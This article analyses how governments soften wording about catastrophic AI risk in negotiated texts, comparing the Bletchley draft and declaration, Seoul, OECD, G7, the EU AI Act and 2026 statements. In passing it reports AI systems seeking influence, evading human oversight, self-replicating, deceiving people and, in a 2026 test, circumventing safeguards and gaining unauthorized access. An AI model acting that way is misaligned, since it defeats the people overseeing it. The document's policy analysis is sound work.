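# Diplomatic euphemisms for catastrophic AI risk in negotiated texts

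## How governments agree on wording, and when a mild phrase is a euphemism

Diplomatic euphemisms for catastrophic AI risk are the mild phrases that governments use in negotiated declarations, resolutions and statements for dangers that researchers describe more bluntly, such as human extinction or people losing control of AI systems. Several governments must accept the wording of such a text before issuing it. Typical phrases include "serious risks", "unintended consequences" and "not fully understood". Some such phrases stand in for a graver term, while others are only vague or cautious. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how governments agree on wording.

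Two texts from 2023 illustrate the difference between plain and diplomatic wording. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Six months later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration runs to well over a thousand words but doesn't use the word "extinction". Its gravest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

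The gap between the May sentence and the Bletchley text is a poor measure of how much the governments softened their wording. Experts who disliked the May sentence could decline to sign it, whereas governments at a summit bargain over the words. The May sentence also gives no cause, so a reader can't tell whether people would die because someone misused an AI system or because nobody could stop one. The Bletchley governments at least mentioned both misuse and "issues of control".

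### Which texts bind

Governments usually bind themselves in law through treaties. The United Nations handbook *Intergovernmental Negotiations and Decision Making at the United Nations* says treaties may require countries to change their domestic laws, and describes declarations as fairly concise statements of high political concern. Resolutions of the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, are recommendations. According to *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a manual from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, the only binding resolutions are those the Security Council adopts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

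Summit declarations and leaders' statements from the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, are political promises that no court can enforce. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issues recommendations that are also not legally binding, though it expects governments that adhere to them to try to carry them out. Even a treaty can contain weak commitments. Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to climate negotiations terminology*, cite an article of the Paris Agreement in which the parties merely "share a long-term vision" on technology.

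A chair's summary is easy to confuse with a negotiated text. After the Bletchley summit, the UK government also published the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a statement it made alone, as chair. A blunt word in such a document is evidence that the host was willing to use it, but not that the other governments accepted it.

### From first draft to adoption

The fullest published guidance on drafting comes from the UN and its climate talks. A summit host can use a looser procedure, but the steps are much the same.

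At the UN, the first draft may come from the secretariat, the chair of the talks, a bloc such as the European Union or a single delegate. At a summit, the host normally writes it, and the draft already includes other people's preferences. Harvey (2021), in *Cop26 Draft Text Annotated*, explained that the British draft at that year's climate summit in Glasgow reflected what all the parties had told the UK rather than the UK's own view. A sensible drafter also leaves out words that somebody is sure to refuse, so some softening probably happens before there is any draft to compare.

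Delegates then go through the text from start to finish, accept small changes, and propose deletions or additions where they cannot accept the wording. Disputed words go into square brackets. A style guide from UNFCCC (2021), the secretariat of the UN climate convention, reserves these brackets in drafts for passages that are optional or still open to discussion. Delegates remove the brackets as they agree. A bracketed draft is about the best evidence outsiders can get of which words governments fought over, because much of the arguing happens in closed working groups, or in still smaller meetings that UN delegates call "informal informals", and these leave no official record. *Climate diplomats decide wording and the world* (Knickmeyer, Ghosal and Borenstein, 2021) quotes the former EU climate negotiator Kelley Kizzier as saying "the bigger the room, the less important the thing" that will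 happen in it.

When delegates cannot settle on a phrase, they can use agreed language, which is wording from a text governments have already adopted. Under United Nations (2017) guidelines, anyone drafting a follow-up resolution should download the earlier adopted text and start from it. Phrases survive this way without anyone choosing them again, so a soft phrase in a new text may reflect a bargain made years earlier.

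Towards the end of a negotiation, delegates trade concessions. The United Nations handbook describes a "package" in which a government gives up some points to keep others, so a phrase can disappear for reasons unrelated to it. Delegates who lack the authority to settle a point accept it *ad referendum*, subject to approval from their capital.

Negotiators can finish a text through a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates the final version and it passes unless a government objects by a deadline. A government that stays silent may support the text or be indifferent to it. The General Assembly used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the United Nations' *Procedure for decision via silence procedure* (2020), a state that objected wrote to the Assembly's president, who then told the members that the silence had been broken. Voting was technically impossible under this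 arrangement, according to IISD's *UN bodies formalize silence procedure for decision making during pandemic* (2020), though states could still explain their positions.

More often governments adopt a text at the meeting by consensus, meaning without a vote, so any participant's firm objection can block a phrase. If consensus fails at the UN, the chair can call a vote. Summits generally have no such fallback, which gives a lot of power to any participant prepared to hold out. At the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, the agreement was nearly finished when India's chief negotiator, Bhupender Yadav, proposed that countries phase coal power "down" instead of "out". Nearly 200 countries accepted the change, and E&E News' *How one word on coal threatened to topple COP 26* (2021) attributes this largely to fear that refusing might mean no deal.

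A government that reluctantly accepts a phrase can still put its own reading on record. It can make an explanation of position when the text is adopted, enter a reservation against a provision it will not comply with, or issue an "interpretive statement" on how it understands the language. These statements are valuable to anyone who studies mild phrases because in them a government commits itself to a particular reading of the shared wording.

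### Preambles, operative paragraphs and verbs

A UN resolution is grammatically one long sentence. It starts with the name of the body, followed by unnumbered preamble paragraphs ("Recalling", "Noting") and then numbered operative paragraphs ("Decides", "Requests"). In climate texts, as Duvic-Paoli and colleagues explain, the preamble gives background and guides interpretation but creates no obligations on its own, and the operative part prevails if the two conflict. A preamble can contain conflicting ideas, and negotiators sometimes use it to include wording that one party wants without binding anyone. A grave word is therefore easier for governments to accept in the preamble. If a danger appears only there, the governments agreed to mention it but did not, in that text, agree to do anything about it.

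Summit declarations often lack this formal split, so the distinction depends on the operative verb, the verb for what the signatories themselves do. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "note" some risks and "resolve" to cooperate. The sentence on catastrophic harm begins with "There is potential" and has no operative verb.

The common verbs run roughly from weak to strong as follows, first those that register a fact and then those that call for action.

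| Verb | What governments do with it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| note, take note of | register that something exists | neutral |
| recognise, acknowledge | accept that something is true | agreement on a fact, no action |
| express concern, warn | signal displeasure or danger | strong as a statement, still no action |
| encourage, invite | ask for action and leave the choice open | weak |
| call upon, request, urge | press for action | stronger, in a disputed order |
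| decide, resolve | settle on something collectively | strongest, unless a weak verb follows |

Most of this order comes from Duvic-Paoli and colleagues. In *生物多様性条約締約国会議決議において使用される動詞とその強弱* (2012), IUCN Japan ranks the verbs used in decisions under the UN biodiversity convention in a broadly similar order, but warns that there are many exceptions.

The weakest phrases on the scale are the best documented. In 2001 the General Assembly reiterated that "notes" and "takes note of" express neither approval nor disapproval. In 2009 climate negotiators "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord because they could not adopt it. But the UN's Legal Counsel advised, in a letter that UNITAR reprints, that taking note of a report without further comment can authorise an action the report proposes, provided that it fits within existing resources.

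"Recognise" is stronger but still commits governments to little. The Irish Times' *UN summit to adopt consensus pact for the future* (2024) pointed out that in the Pact for the Future, which the UN's 193 members were about to adopt by consensus in September 2024, governments recognised an urgent need to reform the Security Council but made no specific proposal for doing so. Verbs like this are also more common than stronger ones. In one climate draft, the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, counted twelve opening verbs that it called passive, such as "notes" and "recognizes", and six active ones. Even "decides", one of the strongest verbs, can commit countries to little, depending on what follows it. Climate negotiators once decided "to invite" countries to begin domestic preparations. "Commit", which is popular in summit texts, is not among the decision verbs listed in the climate guide. Its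 ordinary meaning makes it one of the stronger verbs, though in a political text the commitment is only political.

Even professionals disagree about the verbs in the middle of the scale. At Glasgow a new draft replaced "urges" with "requests", and delegates could not work out whether the text had become weaker. Kizzier thought "request" was stronger because it implies a legal requirement in diplomatic usage. UN lawyers in New York told the British hosts the same, according to The National's *What's in a word* (2021). A presidency official told Climate Home News that the change was in line with the language of the Paris Agreement, as reported in *Draft Glasgow pact calls on countries to submit new climate plans*. Three years later Duvic-Paoli and colleagues still ranked "urges" above "requests". No official ranking exists. Gruenberg, who studied the Security Council's first 1,794 resolutions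 for a 2009 law-journal article, found that neither the UN nor the Council had ever defined a hierarchy, so he had to build his own from dictionaries and context. Small differences between verbs are therefore weak evidence of what governments meant, unlike large ones such as the gap between "note" and "resolve".

### The plain terms

A phrase is mild only in comparison with a plainer term. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims that differ from what its developers or users intended. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A misaligned system may be too weak to resist correction, and people could hand so many decisions to well-behaved systems that they cannot take them back. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, which requires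 neither misalignment nor loss of control.

Other terms describe how bad the outcome is. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. The threshold differs between texts, and governments often don't state one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. An attack that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. Much of this discussion concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

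A term for a cause cannot be a euphemism for an outcome. "Issues of control" might be a soft way of writing "loss of control", but not "extinction", even if a reader believes that loss of control would lead to extinction.

### Euphemism and its neighbours

A euphemism is a milder phrase that a writer uses instead of a plainer term for the same thing. Negotiators can soften a sentence in several other ways, and a euphemism differs from these mainly because it refers to the same thing as the plainer term.

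A hedge, such as "may" or "potential", makes the signatories' claim less firm without softening the description of the danger. "AI may cause human extinction" is hedged, but it states the danger plainly. "May" hedges a risk only when it expresses likelihood. In their study of Security Council resolutions on Syria, De la Rosa and Romero distinguish modal verbs that concern likelihood from those that concern duty or permission. When the Paris Agreement provides that a country "may" adjust its climate plan, the word gives permission.

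An umbrella term covers a grave danger along with many lesser ones, without singling it out. The expert statement of May 2023 contains one, "societal-scale risks", but the word "extinction" appears a few words earlier.

Constructive ambiguity, wording left open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all sign, is the hardest to separate from euphemism. Brookings' *When ambiguity is destructive* traces the technique to the US diplomat Henry Kissinger in the 1970s and blames it for prolonging and finally dooming the Oslo peace process between Israelis and Palestinians. Troitskiy's *When is 'Enough' Enough* is more favourable. It argues that unclear wording can help negotiators close a deal, and counts the Iran nuclear deal among its examples of constructively ambiguous compromises. Negotiators who use a euphemism know which danger the phrase means and prefer not to name it, whereas constructively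 ambiguous wording has no single meaning for them to know. The same words can be either, and it may take a government's explanation of position, if any government made one, to show which.

Plain omission leaves no phrase to examine. The danger is just not there.

### Three tests

It is hard to argue that the plainer term "extinction" was unavailable after May 2023, at least in English and in public debate. Governments might still regard such a word as out of bounds in consensus diplomacy, but climate texts suggest that they could accept it. The preamble to a 2013 decision of the UN climate conference warns that "climate change represents an urgent and potentially irreversible threat to human societies". Those governments had two decades of joint climate science and negotiation behind them, which AI negotiators do not, but the decision shows that consensus texts can include grave language.

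The strongest sign of deliberate softening is an earlier draft that used a plainer term, because it shows that negotiators had that term in front of them and chose a milder one. If a draft lacks the plainer term, we can conclude much less, since the drafter may have anticipated an objection or negotiators may have discussed the term in a closed room. A phrase can be a euphemism without any draft to compare it with. Drafts help show whether the softening was intended, but good evidence of intent is scarce.

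A mild phrase is a euphemism only if it refers to the same danger as the plain term. One way to check is to put the plain term back and see whether the sentence is still about the same events. In the coal dispute in Glasgow, India's amendment replaced "phase out" in the draft with "phase down". Phasing coal down is a smaller undertaking than phasing it out, so the new wording was a weaker promise rather than a euphemism.

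In an invented example, a draft reads "We note that humans may lose control of advanced systems," and a later version reads "We note that advanced systems may come to operate beyond the reach of human intervention." The danger is the same, since people cannot correct or stop a system that is beyond their intervention. The later wording is a euphemism because negotiators had seen the plainer term and could have used it. The hedge "may" and the neutral verb "note" appear in both versions, so neither contributes to the softening.

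Another draft might read "We recognise that AI presents challenges for our societies, including the loss of human control", and delegates might strike out everything after "societies". Again a plain term was available, but "challenges" also covers job losses, biased hiring software and electricity bills, so nobody who had missed the draft could infer loss of control from it. "Challenges" is an umbrella term, and the deletion is an omission. For a reader who cares about the danger, this is arguably worse than the euphemism, because a government that signed the sentence can later truthfully deny that it agreed to anything about losing control.

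## Phrases for losing control of AI systems

Part of the British hosts' 16 October draft of the Bletchley Declaration reached the press about two weeks before the summit. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted passages from it in the Bloomberg article *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. One passage concerned control problems "where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". In the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union accepted, dated 1 November, the corresponding words are "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

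Readers learn from the October wording that an AI system might try to gain power at people's expense, but they would probably gather from the November wording that AI products sometimes do things their makers did not want.

### The October draft and the final declaration

Bloomberg quoted only a handful of sentences. This table sets them beside the text that the UK government published.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November | Effect |
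|---|---|---|
| control issues "where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | much softer |
| "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" | softer |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" | softer |
| narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" | narrow AI with "capabilities that cause harm" | slightly softer |
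| "potentially dangerous" (twice) | "potentially harmful" (twice) | slightly softer |
| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe | weaker duty |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | slightly graver |
| capabilities "not fully understood" | capabilities "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" | graver |

Bloomberg quoted four uses of "dangerous" from the draft, but the word does not appear anywhere in the final declaration. This suggests that somebody objected to the word itself, since delegates who disliked only one sentence would probably have amended just that sentence. "Harmful" is only a little milder than "dangerous". "Significant" is weaker still, because a model's most significant capabilities could simply be its most impressive ones, including those that make it useful.

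The draft also ranked the risks, describing misuse and control problems as the "most significant" dangers at the frontier. In the final November text they are only "substantial", and the risks "may arise" rather than "arise". A government that doubted AI could ever escape human control could sign the final text without agreeing that this danger outranked the others, which probably mattered more to sceptics than the choice of adjective.

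Some of the changes made the wording stronger. The drafters also kept "catastrophic", although Bloomberg had put "catastrophic harm" in its headline and every delegation had time to object. "Serious" harm sounds somewhat worse than "significant" harm, but the drafters may have made that change only to avoid repetition, since "significant" had replaced "dangerous" later in the same sentence. The addition of "hard to predict" looks more deliberate, because the host had already made the same point. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper for participants and the public, describes the capabilities of coming models as "very difficult to predict", sometimes even for the people who build them.

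The final declaration also asks developers to explain how they will monitor harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Those words are missing from Bloomberg's quotation of the same sentence. The governments may have added them, or the reporters may have stopped quoting early.

The negotiators accepted that the harm could be catastrophic, but removed the suggestion that an AI system might be trying to cause some of it.

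### Who asked for the changes

There seems to be no public record of which government asked for which change, though the timing offers a small clue. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, and a person familiar with the draft told Milligan and Deutsch that the UK was close to a final version. If the British hosts thought on 16 October that they were nearly finished, the later changes probably came from other participants, though the hosts may also have changed their minds.

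The same report contains the only clue about a particular delegation. The European Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's AI legislation, including a focus on misuse in cyber-attacks and on what the reporters call "the ability for advanced systems to lose control". Since it wanted this subject covered, the Commission is unlikely to have asked for vaguer language, though it may have preferred different wording.

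There is little evidence on whether China was responsible for the wording, though Western readers might suspect it was. Fortune (2023) relayed a Financial Times report that several of the Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than those in the declaration, because of AI's "existential risk to humanity". Academics do not negotiate for their government, so their signatures do not show what Beijing sought in the negotiations.

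On 30 October, the same week as the Bletchley summit, the G7 issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which encourages developers to share information on "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". All seven G7 countries and the EU were also at Bletchley. Since they accepted "dangerous" in the code, the objection to the word in the Bletchley declaration may have come from one of the other 21 countries. This is weak evidence, because the code is addressed to companies, and a government might accept a word there but object to it in a declaration that its own ministers approve.

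The summit addressed loss of control explicitly. The UK's introductory paper named two categories of risk as the focus of the meeting, misuse and "Loss of control risks". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* listed a session called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session, and her summary appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of notes from the roundtable chairs. The summary acknowledges that current models pose no existential risk, but adds that there was not enough evidence to rule out future frontier AI posing "an existential threat" if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It also mentions a possible pause in some aspects of development. The UK published these notes on the same day as the declaration, as chair of the summit and not as government policy.

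The idea in the draft was also still in circulation. According to the Philippine news site Rappler, the risks identified at the summit included AI systems that increase their influence of their own accord, though this danger remained "hypothetical". Ministers could evidently discuss it in a closed session and the host could mention it in print, as long as the other governments did not have to sign the text.

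Scientific disagreement is another possible explanation, besides squeamishness. In 2023 the claim that AI systems might seek power was scientifically contentious. A discussion paper that the UK government had commissioned for the summit identified loss of control as one of the main dangers, but a passage reproduced in the forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper* calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". A delegate who had read this could reasonably object to a draft that listed loss of control among the most significant dangers.

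That objection justifies a hedge or a lower place in the ranking, and the sceptics got both. It does not explain why negotiators also replaced the description of the danger. The draft already hedged with "may seek", and they could have weakened the claim further by attributing it to "some experts".

### What each word of the final phrase leaves out

"Unintended" comes just after "intentional misuse" in the declaration, which implies that people either mean to do harm with AI or harm happens without their meaning it. The wording resembles the common phrase "unintended consequences". Researchers who worry about misaligned systems expect that a system might intend an outcome that people did not, in the sense that its behaviour would be directed towards that outcome, and the wording omits this possibility. AI systems were the grammatical subject of "seek", "increase" and "reduce" in the draft,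 but the final phrase does not describe an AI system doing anything. "Unintended" also excludes a person who deliberately builds a system that nobody can switch off, unless this counts as misuse.

The word "issue" doesn't indicate how serious a problem is. An "issue of control" could be a chatbot ignoring an instruction or a system disabling every means of shutting it down. "Loss," by contrast, describes an event with a result that may be permanent. The plural "issues" is slightly worse than the singular because it sounds like a collection of faults that engineers will work through one by one.

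"Control" is the plainest word in the phrase. The draft had "human control", but the final text omits "human", so readers have to work out who is controlling what. The words "human intent" at the end help, though they describe what people want rather than what they can do.

"Relating to" leaves open how control and alignment are connected. Misalignment could be a cause of the control problem, one kind of it, or a neighbouring topic.

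"Alignment" means that an AI system pursues the aims people intend. The declaration does not use the word for failing to achieve this, "misalignment". The governments also do not mention what a system might pursue instead, or whose intent counts when a developer, a customer and the public want different things. A phrase tied to alignment does not obviously cover people who depend too heavily on aligned systems, although Teo's summary of the same day warned about overreliance on AI.

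Much of this wording probably came from the British introductory paper, which attributes loss of control risks to advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". The final phrase is close to a shortened version of that sentence without the word "loss". The negotiators may have reused the host's earlier vocabulary and dropped its plainest term.

Strictly, "issues of control relating to alignment" is an umbrella term, although a small one, because it covers many trivial problems as well as a misaligned system escaping human control. The draft shows that negotiators had some plainer wording in front of them, but that wording may not refer to the same danger. For a specialist in 2023, the phrase would have worked as a euphemism, because "control" and "alignment" together pointed to one well-known worry. Most officials and journalists were not specialists,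 and the phrase hid more from them.

One advantage of the broader final wording is that it also covers systems that slip out of control because of a design error, without seeking influence. The draft described control problems only as cases in which a system seeks influence, but some of these other cases could also be grave.

### Override, self-replication and human oversight

Governments also refer to losing control of AI by describing the remedy and leaving the danger implied. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and ministers revised it in May 2024. One revised clause, quoted in full on the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* page, provides for mechanisms so that systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely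 as needed".

The three verbs correspond closely to the definition of loss of control. Overriding a system means directing it against its current course, repairing it means correcting it, and decommissioning it means stopping it for good. The OECD clause is therefore, in substance, about keeping control, but it doesn't suggest that the mechanisms might fail or that a capable system might resist them. "Decommission" is a word also used for retiring old power stations. The clause also doesn't say who does the overriding. The OECD explains in its background note that the 2024 changes were meant to let systems be overridden "by human interaction", but those words are not in the clause, so one automated system could override another and satisfy the text.

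The provision also hedges the duty itself. The mechanisms "should" exist "as appropriate", for use "as needed", and this wording would weaken the clause just as much if it had named the danger outright.

The G7's Hiroshima code instead describes a mechanism without its consequence. Its list of risks to which developers should "devote attention" includes models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". A program that copies itself is easy to picture, but the code does not explain the danger, which is that people may be unable to shut down a system whose copies are running on computers they cannot find. The words "training other models" also broaden the clause to cover an everyday engineering practice, since developers routinely use one model to help train another.

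The self-replication clause comes between risks to critical infrastructure and risks of bias, and nothing marks it as graver than either. *G7 warns of AI self replication risk*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, still singled it out, along with the clause on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The article took the two clauses as tacit endorsement of the view that AI may pose an existential risk. That reading goes too far, because the G7 asked companies to pay attention to self-replication "as appropriate", and a government could agree to this while thinking the idea of extinction by AI absurd.

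The G7's Hiroshima code also asks organisations to share information on "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The actors here are almost certainly human. The code builds on the OECD principles, and the OECD uses "AI actor" to mean a person or organisation with an active role in developing or running AI. A reader in 2026 may instead think of AI agents breaking out of a test.

"Human oversight" is the most durable of the substitutes. The Bletchley Declaration includes "appropriate human oversight" in a long list with privacy, fairness and ethics. The OECD's principle on human rights calls for a "capacity for human agency and oversight". In these texts, the phrase usually suggests an official reviewing a computer's decision about a loan or a benefit claim. Governments had already accepted the phrase for ordinary AI, so they could use it as agreed language when they wanted to discuss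 something more serious.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which followed the Bletchley summit, ministers recognised in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* that "severe risks" could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They listed ways this might happen, such as getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human permission.

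This is much plainer than Bletchley. The AI system is again the actor, as in the October draft. "Propensity" is a technical word, but it refers to what a system tends to do, not just what it can do, so it restores some of the meaning of "may seek". The ministers also acknowledged the "necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models. Their predecessors had avoided the negative word "misalignment", but the ministers still did not write "loss of control".

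Oversight means that people can see and judge what a system does, and control means that they can change it. A system might deceive a supervisor about one small task and still be easy to switch off, or people might see everything a system does and be unable to stop it. In practice, losing oversight may lead to losing control, since it is hard to correct behaviour that nobody has noticed. Still, "evade human oversight" is not a true euphemism for losing control, because it describes a step towards that loss more exactly than the loss itself.

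Teo's roundtable summary at Bletchley included the question of whether developers could ever build systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". Six months later, the ministers' wording at Seoul was "evade human oversight", without "and control". This may be a coincidence, since the expression was fairly common and no published draft shows a deletion.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the Seoul statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley declaration but did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The change in signatories is little evidence that China's absence led to the plainer wording, because officials had also had another half a year of discussion and the statement has more room for detail than a summit declaration.

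### From Bletchley into European law

The Bletchley phrase soon appeared in legislation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. *Recital 110*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, lists what such risks might be. It repeats the Bletchley wording exactly, from "potential intentional misuse" to "human intent". The self-replication clause from Hiroshima follows a few lines later, along with the G7's items on weapons, cyber-attacks and critical infrastructure.

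The EU's lawmakers introduced this whole passage as a list of matters that "international approaches have so far identified". This let them include the danger of AI escaping control without describing it in their own voice. Their own examples of systemic risk, earlier in the recital, are major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and similar harms.

A recital resembles the preamble of a UN resolution. According to *Recitals*, a reference page on the Act, a recital creates no obligation of its own, but courts and regulators consult it when an article is ambiguous. A judge might therefore one day need to interpret a phrase that negotiators agreed on under time pressure for an unenforceable political declaration.

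The first people who had to make practical sense of it were the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policy to lead work on the code's safety and security chapter, according to a statement by the chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter, dated July 2025, covers only providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

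According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires providers always to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The weapons and cyber items have nearly the same names as in Recital 110. The code's list does not use the term "issue of control". Its "loss of control" is the obvious counterpart of the Bletchley phrase and probably also covers the Hiroshima clause on self-replication.

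The change makes practical sense because providers have to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it is not, take measures and repeat the process until it is. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, notes that providers are expected to go through these steps for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. A company can ask how likely it is that people will lose control of a model, but it would struggle to estimate the likelihood of "unintended issues", because some issues are certain and most hardly matter.

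The Commission also interpreted the softer phrase in Recital 110 of the AI Act as referring to loss of control. Its press release on the code, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, refers to "risks related to loss of control over the model" and states that the Act obliges providers to assess and mitigate such risks. Recital 110 does not contain the words "loss of control".

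This is good evidence of how the EU understands the wording, and it fits what Bloomberg reported about the Commission's wishes before Bletchley. The British summit papers suggest that the host read it the same way. So at least two participants took "issues of control" to include loss of control. We cannot tell from the European texts how Indonesia or Saudi Arabia understood the phrase, or whether their officials thought about it much. The experts who wrote the code did not need the consent of 28 governments, so their plain language is evidence of what the phrase can mean in practice, but not of what a summit would have accepted.

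### Plainer wording in 2026

By September 2026, governments had real incidents to describe. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI, according to *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The full text is on the Finnish president's website.

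The leaders wrote that "we have seen" AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The Bletchley draft had described what systems "may seek" to do, and the Seoul ministers had recognised what models "could" do. The leaders did not hedge, because they were reporting something that had happened. At Bletchley, a "must" in the draft had become a "should", and "oversight" had often been used in place of "control". The leaders used "must" and both nouns when they demanded that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

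The Call is less blunt about the danger. It describes "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", a phrase that could come from almost any AI declaration. The leaders stated what must remain true but not what would happen otherwise, and "loss of control" does not appear. In the title, "control of frontier AI models" can mean either that people are able to stop a model or that governments regulate models as they regulate weapons exports. The text supports both readings, since it also proposes an international institution that could convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". The Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), is more specific and gives the aim as ensuring that the most advanced models remain under humanity's control.

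Twenty-two leaders had signed at launch. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Nordic and Baltic: Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both its president and its prime minister), Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- elsewhere in Europe: Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, with Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission
- Africa, Asia and the Middle East: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
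- Australia and Canada

The Call stayed open for other leaders to sign, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were not among the initial signatories. Leaders who disliked the Call could decline to sign it, as experts could with the extinction statement of May 2023, so Finland and Norway had less reason than the drafters at Bletchley to accommodate the most reluctant government.

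The plain term finally appeared in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

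The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on dangerous misuse and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The word "dangerous" returns three years after it disappeared from the Bletchley text, and the new text uses "misalignment" rather than "alignment". The placement of these words also matters somewhat, because they fall under the operative verb "are committed to" rather than in an introductory paragraph.

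It makes more sense to read "including loss of control" with "risks", so that losing control is one possible result of autonomy or misalignment. The mention of "growing autonomy" is then useful because it can cover people who hand over too much to systems that behave well, a case the Bletchley phrase missed. The grammar also allows loss of control to be read as a kind of misalignment, but that confuses a possible cause with its effect.

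A second expression in the Paris text, "serious cyber and AI control incidents", is harder to interpret because the signatories do not define a control incident. Presumably it is an occasion when an AI system acts outside the limits that people have set for it, as the agents in the OpenAI test did. "Incident" is milder than "loss", but it seems apt here, because people have not lost control for good when an agent breaks out of a test and is then shut down. The verb "recognize" is weak, however. The signatories declare themselves committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" in general, but on control incidents they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information, strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

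The companies made the firmest promise about control, committing to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Lawyers routinely add "within their control" to commitments because nobody wants to promise something that depends on others. Here, though, the phrase means the promise would not cover copies a model had made of itself on computers its developer could not reach.

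## Words for how bad the harm could be

Negotiators usually describe the size of a harm with a single adjective, separately from phrases like "issues of control", which concern its cause. Six adjectives are common in texts on AI and global risk. From mildest to gravest, they are "significant", "substantial", "serious", "severe", "catastrophic" and "existential". This order comes from ordinary English, not from any official list.

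All six appear in just three texts: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Pact for the Future. The Pact is a September 2024 agreement on subjects from poverty to outer space. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) reproduces it with its two annexes.

| Adjective | Text | What it describes | Definition |
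|---|---|---|---|
| significant | Bletchley | risks from AI in general | none |
| substantial | Bletchley | risks from misuse and control problems | none |
| serious | Bletchley | harm from frontier models | none |
| serious | Pact for the Future | risks to women and girls from rapid technological change | none |
| severe | Seoul | risks from frontier models | none, but two examples and a plan to set thresholds |
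| catastrophic | Bletchley | harm from frontier models | none |
| catastrophic | Pact for the Future | global risks in general | none |
| existential | Pact for the Future | global risks in general | none |

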